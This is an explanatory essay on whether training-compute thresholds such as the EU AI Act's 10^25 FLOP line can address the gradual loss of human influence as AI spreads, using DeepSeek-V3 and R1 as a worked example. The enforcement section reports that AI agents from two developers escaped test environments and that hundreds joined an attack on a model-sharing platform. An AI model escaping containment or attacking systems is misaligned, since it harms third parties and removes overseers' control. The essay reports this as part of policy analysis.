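# Training-Compute Thresholds and the Gradual Loss of Human Influence through Widespread AI Deployment

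## What a compute threshold counts and how people could lose influence gradually

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff on the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model. Developers whose models exceed it take on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets its cutoff at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26. Supporters of these rules mostly worry about misuse and accidents, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

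Gradual disempowerment is a different danger. Jan Kulveit and co-authors described it in a January 2025 paper as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over work and judgement that used to come from people. Without any machine suddenly seizing power, many ordinary systems, some of them small and cheap, could bring it about because offices, shops, publishers and ministries find them useful. Critics of compute thresholds argue that a number fixed at the end of training cannot measure this process. Defenders answer that thresholds serve a different purpose and that other rules should address gradual disempowerment.

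### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, the kind of arithmetic AI models run on. A FLOP count is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations per second. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work, which performs up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, a developer would need about 4,100 of these chips running at full rated speed, and more in practice because chips run below that speed in real training.

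A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer runs the model over vast amounts of data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Once the developer or a customer deploys the model, each answer to a user takes further arithmetic, called inference compute. One answer takes very little compute next to the training run, but a popular system may serve hundreds of millions of people, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total for all their requests can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute grows for as long as anyone uses the model.

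Where training ends is partly a matter of choice. Developers first pre-train a model in one long run on general data, then fine-tune it in shorter runs that adapt it to instructions or to a particular task. EU lawmakers count both stages in Recital 111 of the AI Act, along with the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and companies would otherwise have to re-measure every adapted version. That figure dates from 2024, and some developers have since put much more compute into the later stages. Heim and Koessler also concede that methods used after pre-training can, with little compute, improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

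The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* covers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one based on the model. In the hardware-based approach, an auditor multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the fraction of that speed they actually reached. In the model-based approach, the auditor multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments (tokens) in the training data, then by about six, since training on one token takes roughly six operations per parameter. By this method, a model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, somewhat under the EU's threshold. The model-based approach is less reliable for models with more complicated designs.

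### Why regulators chose it

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it, because the company has to reserve chips and money well ahead. In the recitals of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lawmakers reasoned from this that providers can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, whereas test scores and user numbers are available only afterwards. Cloud companies can also check the total compute from their own records without seeing the developer's data or design.

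A compute threshold also affects only a few companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. These figures exclude staff and assume a rental price they call optimistic. A threshold that high spares universities and small firms the paperwork, but this advantage shrinks as hardware gets cheaper. In the data they cite, the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every 2.1 years.

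The most important reason, and the most disputed, is that training compute has correlated with capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers raise compute together with data and parameters. Lower error generally brings more ability at practical tasks, though unevenly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its 2020 language model, the smaller versions could barely do sums, and performance then jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The case for compute thresholds therefore infers error from compute, capability from error and risk from capability, and each of these inferences is imperfect. Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The European Commission considers it an "imperfect proxy" but the most appropriate approach for now, according to the law firm Slaughter and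 May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Where the harm comes from how an organisation applies a model, as with bias in hiring, they want rules on the application. They also make a claim relevant to gradual disempowerment, that a model's capabilities give some indication of how widely people will use it and how heavily they will rely on it. If that holds, training compute carries some information about dependence on AI, though only indirectly.

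### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and co-authors build their case in six steps:

1. People live within large systems such as the economy, culture and the state. At present these serve human interests tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people a hold over them even when nobody is trying to steer.
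3. If AI lets these systems run with less human labour and thought, both holds weaken, and what the systems produce can drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue such rewards more effectively than humans do, and so push the results further from human wishes.
5. The systems affect one another. A company with economic power can buy political influence, favourable regulation then brings it more economic power, and a loss of human influence in one place speeds up losses elsewhere.
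6. If the drift goes on in several systems at once, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and co-authors expect that state to be permanent and think it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

The argument that people could gradually lose influence depends mostly on the claim that they lose it when institutions stop needing them. People have explicit influence when they deliberately steer institutions, and implicit influence when institutions cannot function without them.

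A customer who dislikes a bakery's bread can buy elsewhere, which is explicit influence. The bakers also have influence, even if they never think about it, because the owner needs them and so has to pay wages and keep conditions good enough for them to stay. An owner who has automated the baking no longer has that reason to do either.

In culture, readers and listeners exercise explicit influence when they choose what to pay attention to. People also have implicit influence because songs, stories and beliefs have so far needed them to make them and pass them on. One of the paper's best points, according to the outside commentary *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that cultural evolution has been limited to forms that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears if AI makes human labour obsolete.

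Elections are the clearest form of explicit influence over the state. People also have implicit influence because the state needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, where soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that drew its revenue from automated firms and policed the streets with machines would have less to fear from ignoring an election result. Kulveit and co-authors therefore expect explicit influence to weaken along with implicit influence in the third step, even if no one loses the right to vote.

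They say implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet been without it. They also hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. The bakery's ordering software and the ministry's sorting program can both work as intended while the need for people keeps shrinking. Critics doubt that AI will replace people on that scale, or that people who no longer work would lose their say.

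### The mismatch

The charge against compute thresholds fits into a short argument:

1. How much influence people lose gradually depends on how much human labour and judgement AI systems replace, and in which institutions. That is a matter of deployment.
2. Training compute does not change with deployment. It is the same for a model with ten users as for one with a billion.
3. Sub-threshold systems, those whose models took less training compute than the cutoff, can do a substantial part of the replacing.
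4. So a cutoff in training compute leaves out a substantial part of the systems that reduce human influence.
5. The duties above the cutoff concern what a model could do in the wrong hands or in an accident. They do not concern how much human participation it replaces.
6. So a developer can fulfil every duty and still do nothing about the loss of influence.

Steps 1 to 4 describe a coverage gap, meaning that the law does not apply to some of the systems that matter. Steps 5 and 6 describe a duty gap, meaning that the law requires the wrong things of the developers it does cover. The two gaps need different fixes. Lowering the cutoff to zero would close the coverage gap, but thousands of small developers would then test their models for dangerous capabilities with no effect on anyone's influence. Keeping the cutoff and rewriting the duties would require developers of frontier models (the most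 capable of their time) to attend to human influence, but would change nothing for developers below the cutoff.

The second premise is true by definition. The third is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it so far is indirect. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, finds that such models are becoming more capable while the hardware to run them gets cheaper. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarises research which found that better hardware and algorithms have narrowed the benchmark lead of models with large training budgets over those with more modest ones. One estimate in the law-journal literature is that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today could be matched three years later by one trained with about 6 × 10^23,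 and a cutoff fixed at 10^25 FLOP would not cover the later model. But a good benchmark score does not show that people have handed work over to a model. Heim and Koessler's link between capability and reliance suggests that firms and governments will give consequential work to the strongest models. If they do, most displacement of human work will happen above the threshold, and the coverage gap will be small.

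Training-compute thresholds are usually judged by whether they guard against catastrophe. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, they work only if models below the line remain non-dangerous in that sense. A model trained with little compute to answer customers' letters easily meets that condition, but it may still be one of the thousands of systems through which an economy comes to need fewer people. A cutoff that is well placed to prevent catastrophic misuse could therefore be badly placed to prevent gradual disempowerment.

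*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the thresholds now in force are based on training compute, treat the trained model as the unit of regulation, and do not address inference. This gives the fifth premise some support, since a rule about a model in isolation barely addresses the institutions around it. Whether the premise holds for a given law depends on how its duties are worded.

Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, objects to relying primarily on compute thresholds because that approach misses how systems affect people and society. The objection is fair when a legislature has few other rules. It is much weaker when the legislature uses compute as a first filter for dangerous models and regulates hiring software or welfare decisions by other means, provided that those means protect human influence.

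### Four questions for any number

Heim and Koessler list five things a policymaker must settle: the risk, the models that could pose it, the metric, the value at which the rule starts to apply, and the requirements. When the risk is gradual disempowerment, four questions largely determine which metric is suitable. They apply equally to training compute and to proposed substitutes such as user counts, company revenue and direct measures of influence.

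1. Does it catch the systems that do the displacing?
2. Does it move when human influence moves?
3. Can an authority measure it?
4. Do the duties it triggers bear on the loss of influence?

A measure can cover every AI system and still track human influence poorly. Suppose a regulator counted all the FLOP that a country uses to run AI. The total would include every system, however small. Yet it would rise if chatbots wrote longer answers, even if nobody's influence changed, and it would barely change if a ministry handed its benefit decisions to a tiny program. The total also wouldn't show whether AI was helping people or replacing them. A doctor who checks her diagnosis with an AI system may use as much compute as a hospital that has replaced the doctor with one. Kulveit and co-authors make it a research priority to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence,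 which suggests that nobody yet has a reliable way to do so.

Training compute is useful as a metric mainly because it is easy to measure, whereas human influence is very hard to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority. In its view, human control still needs a formal framework that defines it even within the armed forces, a far narrower setting than a whole society. Heim and Koessler describe a general trade-off in which metrics that follow a risk closely tend to be hard to measure. They advise attaching only light duties, such as notification, to a crude metric and keeping heavier ones for metrics that follow the risk better.

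That advice limits what can follow from the fourth question. An authority with only a rough number could justify asking companies for information but would struggle to justify requiring them to keep people in particular jobs. What a duty requires matters as much as how burdensome it is. Guarding a model's parameters against theft does not change how much influence people have, but a duty to keep an official who can overturn the system's decisions might preserve some of it. A legislature could impose that duty without any number.

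## The EU AI Act's line at 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, apply regardless of training compute. Its rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many other products, rely heavily on it. How well the criticism of compute thresholds applies in Europe therefore depends on which models the general-purpose rules cover and whether the duties they impose are relevant to human influence.

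### What goes into the total

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the general rule is that a developer counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

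The total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. If a company has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it builds a new model by merging the parameters of older ones, it adds the compute used to train them.

Developers may leave out compute used for testing, for research that only informed their staff, and for helper models, such as those that score answers during training. When they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, they may also leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

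The distillation exclusion matters most for the coverage gap. Suppose one company has spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model. A second company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, some of which the large model wrote. At six operations per parameter and token, training the small model takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if generating the large model's text took as much compute again, the total would be about a quarter of the EU's threshold, because the 5 × 10^25 FLOP spent on the large model is not counted. If one company made both models, the small one could fall under the large one's duties, because the Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as further development of the same model.

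The total is also approximate. Providers may report any estimate that in their best judgement is accurate to within 30%, so an honest developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report a figure just under the line. A provider that keeps training a model after putting it on the market must add that compute to the total, so the model may cross the line later.

### Two numbers and a presumption

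The Commission uses a lower number, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after removing from its reference examples several models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

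The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the general-purpose rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 can fall under them. This matters for gradual disempowerment because a lot of clerical work is narrow. A program that only ranks insurance claims could replace a whole department without being a general-purpose model, whatever its training compute.

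Above 10^25 FLOP, Article 51 creates a legal presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model joins the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 52 sets the procedure:

1. The provider estimates the compute before the large pre-training run begins.
2. If it expects to cross the line, it notifies the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most.
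3. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The burden of proof lies with the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it accepts, the extra duties end.

A provider can win this argument by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards, which the Commission regards as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability and expects the standard to rise. A developer with a model just above 10^25 FLOP should therefore find it easier each year to show that the model has fallen behind and to leave the class. The number of people who use the model is irrelevant to this argument, which concerns only capabilities.

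The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The model must have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission judges this by criteria in an annex, which include the number of business users. Designation is the only route into the class that can depend on deployment. In principle, the Commission could use it for a modest model that half of Europe's offices relied on. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months.

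The Commission may change the number, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Lawmakers gave it this power to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower the number, and growth in the compute used to train the most advanced models would be a reason to raise it, but wider use of AI would not be a reason to do either.

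The Act's rules for models don't cover most companies that deploy them. Slaughter and May explain that a company that adapts another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with exactly 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small fraction of this, so a bank that adapts a frontier model to replace its call centre will almost never count as a provider. The original developer keeps its duties, but the bank has none under these provisions, even though it decides how many people to replace.

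### The duties

Articles 53 to 55 attach duties to each class of model. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

| Class of model | What brings a model in | Main duties under the model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | Narrow ability, or usually less than 10^23 FLOP | None |
| General-purpose | Broad ability, with 10^23 FLOP as an indication | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
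| General-purpose with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP as a presumption, or designation | All of the above, plus model evaluations, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |

Providers of open-source models can escape the documentation duties under certain conditions, but not if the model belongs to the systemic-risk class.

Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the systemic-risk class. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the chairs who led the drafting give OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus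 as examples of the models they had in mind.

The safety chapter sets out how to "assess and mitigate systemic risks". A signatory lists the risks, writes scenarios of how each could come about, estimates how likely and how severe each is, and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that signatories must send the results to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, before they place a model on the market. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

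CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they compile a list of these from risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The analysis mentions harm to democratic processes as an example.

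### Whether any duty covers a slow loss of influence

Article 3 defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. Gradual disempowerment easily fits the second and third parts. If AI made institutions independent of human labour, it would affect society as a whole, and the effect would spread through those companies.

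The obstacle is the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. If only those models can take over enough human work to weaken people's influence over institutions, then gradual disempowerment meets the requirement and falls under Article 55. If models below the threshold can take over much of that work too, the risk is not specific to the advanced ones, and a provider has a good argument for leaving it out of its assessment. The more people these smaller models displace, the weaker the legal ground for making frontier developers address displacement.

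None of the four risks that signatories must always assess describes people becoming unnecessary. Loss of control sounds similar, but the European Commission's website explains it as loss of control over the model. An insurer can fully control its claims software and still have no employees whose objections management needs to hear. Harmful manipulation is the closest match, because it covers part of what Kulveit and co-authors say about culture. A system that distorts voters' beliefs reduces their influence over the state. But Kulveit and co-authors say people also lose influence over culture when they happily befriend machines, and read and watch what machines produce, even if nobody designed the machines to mislead them.

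The open list is more promising. A signatory could decide that its model threatens democratic processes or societal well-being by making governments less dependent on their citizens, write a scenario for that risk, and propose safeguards. The categories that ALLAI describes don't rule this out. But the signatory sells the model, so it would have to raise the issue against its own commercial interest, and there is no accepted way to measure the risk.

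The safety chapter's scope makes this harder still. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that the chapter concerns models, not AI systems, which are the finished products that companies deploy. Whether a hospital uses a model to help its doctors or replace them depends mostly on the product and the hospital.

Incident reporting is no better suited to a slow change. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Each involves an event or malfunction with a date. If a ministry stops replacing caseworkers who retire, and one retires each month, there is no incident to report in any month.

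One duty depends partly on deployment. Providers in the systemic-risk class must continuously assess and reduce risks while a model is in use, which the Commission considers part of the model's lifecycle. A provider's assessment should therefore change with the number of users, even though training compute does not. If the AI Office decided that dependence on AI was a systemic risk, it could ask for information on it under this duty. The duty gap in the EU therefore depends mainly on which risks companies and the AI Office choose to list as systemic. The Commission would not necessarily need a new law to narrow the gap for models above the line. For systems below it, the only option under the model rules is designation.

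### Where enforcement stands at the end of 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

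The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not loosen these rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, while most of the rules on high-risk uses were delayed from August 2026 to December 2027. Lawmakers also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models and of AI inside very large online platforms, so the office oversees some deployed products as well as models.

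As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 figure or designated any model below it. It began by sending requests for information in late August, and in October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, as Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not imply that any company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the questions concerned safety measures, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

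The Commission sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents from both companies escaped from test environments during the summer. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Virkkunen told the journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

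Defenders of the threshold can fairly cite this episode. The danger came from highly capable models at two of the largest developers, the kind of company a compute threshold is meant to identify, and the AI Office had a legal basis for asking about it. The episode also shows that a new regulator's attention goes to conspicuous events, such as an attack by escaped agents, which makes headlines and leaves logs. If officials sometimes learn even of such attacks from newspapers, they are unlikely to notice a ministry's work gradually moving from staff to AI systems unless they look for it.

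The AI Act's scientific panel may yet examine the gradual loss of human influence. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the areas that the panel discussed for its first work in November 2026, including "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". "Socio-technical risks" usually means risks that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, which could include dependence on AI. The panel can also send the Commission the alerts that lead to designation. But it is only beginning to define this work, and four of the five areas on its list concern evaluations or the hazards that signatories must always assess.

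### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. They expect 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they expect 81 models by then, up from two.

They reach these figures by projecting the world's AI compute and dividing it among models of different sizes:

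1. They assume that total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one estimate of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They concede that the weighting is subjective.
2. They assign 40% of that compute to training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research and to running models.
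3. They assume that the largest model of each year takes a certain share of the training compute, and draw that share at random from a range based on past years.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023, using 296 models from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the compute, and those in the next band down took about 9%.

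The fourth step explains most of the result. Each band of models has roughly ten times as much total compute as the band below it, but each model in it also takes about ten times as much to train, so every band contains a similar number of models. As the largest training runs grow, more bands lie above a fixed threshold. By contrast, Kumar and Manning estimate that a relative threshold covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

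The forecast may differ from the number of models that will fall under the AI Act, because some models above 10^25 FLOP will never reach the European market and the Commission may change the threshold. But the database contains only notable models, which makes the forecast more likely to be too low. The database is least complete far below the frontier, where most of the low-compute systems that worry critics of thresholds would be.

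A fixed line can cover more models each year and still miss a growing number of capable systems, because developers use more compute while better algorithms make models below the line more capable. For gradual disempowerment, the number of models above the line is weak evidence either way, since it does not show whether employers hand work to those models or to cheaper ones. The forecast is more useful for estimating the workload of the AI Office, which would have to supervise about five times as many models as in 2025 if the threshold stayed the same.

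### The filter defence and its critics

A study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, applies the first filter from Heim and Koessler's paper to the EU. They recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models but advise against using it to track a particular level of capability over time, because algorithms keep improving. Heim co-wrote both works, so they are not independent support for each other. The Joint Research Centre does not present the study as the Commission's view.

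Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has loosened, because developers now gain capability from computation when a model answers, from synthetic data, and from training methods in which models learn from their own attempts. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before deployment, because no alternative combines the qualities a regulator needs as well.

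This defence partly answers the charge that the threshold misses gradual disempowerment. It is unfair to fault a filter for frontier models for letting ordinary software through. To correct mistakes, the Act also lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the line. But these corrections, like the filter, are meant to find models comparable to the most advanced ones. Following the advice to cover only 10 to 20 models would also mean steadily raising the threshold or setting it relative to the largest training run, and either change would leave more systems below it. Defenders who accept this have to rely on other rules for the diffuse risk. In the EU, the obvious candidates are the rules on high-risk uses, most of which employers and public authorities will not have to follow until December 2027.

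Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, better algorithms and techniques applied after pre-training let small models outperform larger ones. In her view, a fixed threshold makes policymakers too confident that they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She suggested thresholds that change as the field does, and a broader index of risk that includes compute as one of several measures.

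For diffuse risks, Hooker is right that a small model can matter more than its training compute suggests, which strengthens the case for a coverage gap. Her remedies help less, because a moving threshold would follow the frontier even more closely than a fixed one, and an index of capability tests would still measure only what a model can do. Two models with identical scores can have very different effects if one is a research demonstration and the other has taken over a tax authority's correspondence. An index would help only if regulators included a measure of how institutions use the model.

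Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the definition of systemic risk on which the threshold depends. They see no reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. In finance, where the term has a longer history, regulators are concerned with how failures spread between institutions, and a bank does not have to be the most sophisticated to start a crisis. They warn that defining systemic risk by compute could miss small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure while covering large models that hardly anyone relies on.

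Hacker and colleagues propose four tests for whether a risk is systemic: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it may be irreversible, and whether it can spread through a complex system in ways that are hard to predict. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and co-authors describe it, would meet all four. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the levels at which a risk can arise, from a single model that everybody uses to AI embedded in public institutions, law enforcement or finance. At that last level, the risk depends on how much the institution relies on the model and hardly at all on the model's size. Of the three criticisms and defences, theirs gives a regulator the strongest reason to treat the loss of human influence as a systemic risk in its own right.

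Their account nevertheless starts from failures, such as biased outputs that spread from one model to many employers, trading systems that react alike in a panic, and policing software that entrenches old prejudice. Gradual disempowerment needs no malfunction, so a regulator who looked only for errors and cascades would miss part of it. Dropping the link to the most advanced models would also mean giving up an easily measured number. To judge how far an institution depends on AI, a regulator would have to find out which tasks it has handed over, whether its staff could still do them, and who can overrule the system.

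## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a widely used system trained below the line

DeepSeek-V3, a capable and popular model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, is a concrete example of the coverage gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 as a general-purpose language model whose parameters anyone can download. A month later, the company released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason at length before answering.

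### V3's training compute

DeepSeek's engineers give the cost of V3 in chip-hours and dollars in their *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but they also give the two numbers that a model-based estimate needs. V3 has 671 billion parameters and is a "mixture of experts". The network contains many smaller sub-networks, and for each token a routing step picks a few of them, so only 37 billion parameters take part in any one calculation. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter and token, the sum is:

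6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. *DeepSeek fa sballare l'AI Act* (Attardi, 2025), a post to an Italian mailing list, gives the same figure. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold, and put V3 in the wrong legal class.

DeepSeek's hardware use makes the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP plausible. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s to reach that total. This is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large run. Later stages took another 124,000 chip-hours, which at the same speed brings the total to about 3.4 × 10^24. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three to change V3's legal position, and the Commission tolerates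 an error of 30%.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the whole run cost $5.576 million. That is more than twice as much per operation as Heim and Koessler assumed, which supports their description of their rental price as optimistic. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it is a poor guide to what a developer must spend to become able to do such a run. The Commission's legal total also excludes research that only informed a developer's staff.

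Both totals also omit the compute that larger models used to write some of V3's training data. DeepSeek's researchers say they trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

### How DeepSeek made R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from V3 after pre-training and gave it questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and a simple program marked each one for correctness and format. The training algorithm compared each mark with the average of the 16 and adjusted the parameters to make above-average answers more likely, while limiting how much each step could change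 the model. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning. During training, the answers grew longer and began to include checks and corrections. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This training took very little compute compared with pre-training. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The maximum length of an answer was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and twice that at the end. If every answer had reached the maximum, the model would have produced about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, the run would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the compute for V3's pre-training. Most answers were much shorter, so the run used less than that.

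The result of this run, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3, added a small set of readable examples, and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on competition maths, barely higher than R1-Zero. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6 to 83.3, and its score on a test that compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 rose from 53.6 to 92.3. An office that wants to hand over its correspondence would care more about these two gains than about the maths score.

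On generous assumptions, R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. It is a good example of the low-compute gains after pre-training that Heim and Koessler warned about.

### How close they came and who used them

DeepSeek's engineers claim that V3 performs comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 trailed both on factual questions in English and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models in academic work, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. Much of this evidence comes from DeepSeek's own tests, and high benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability.

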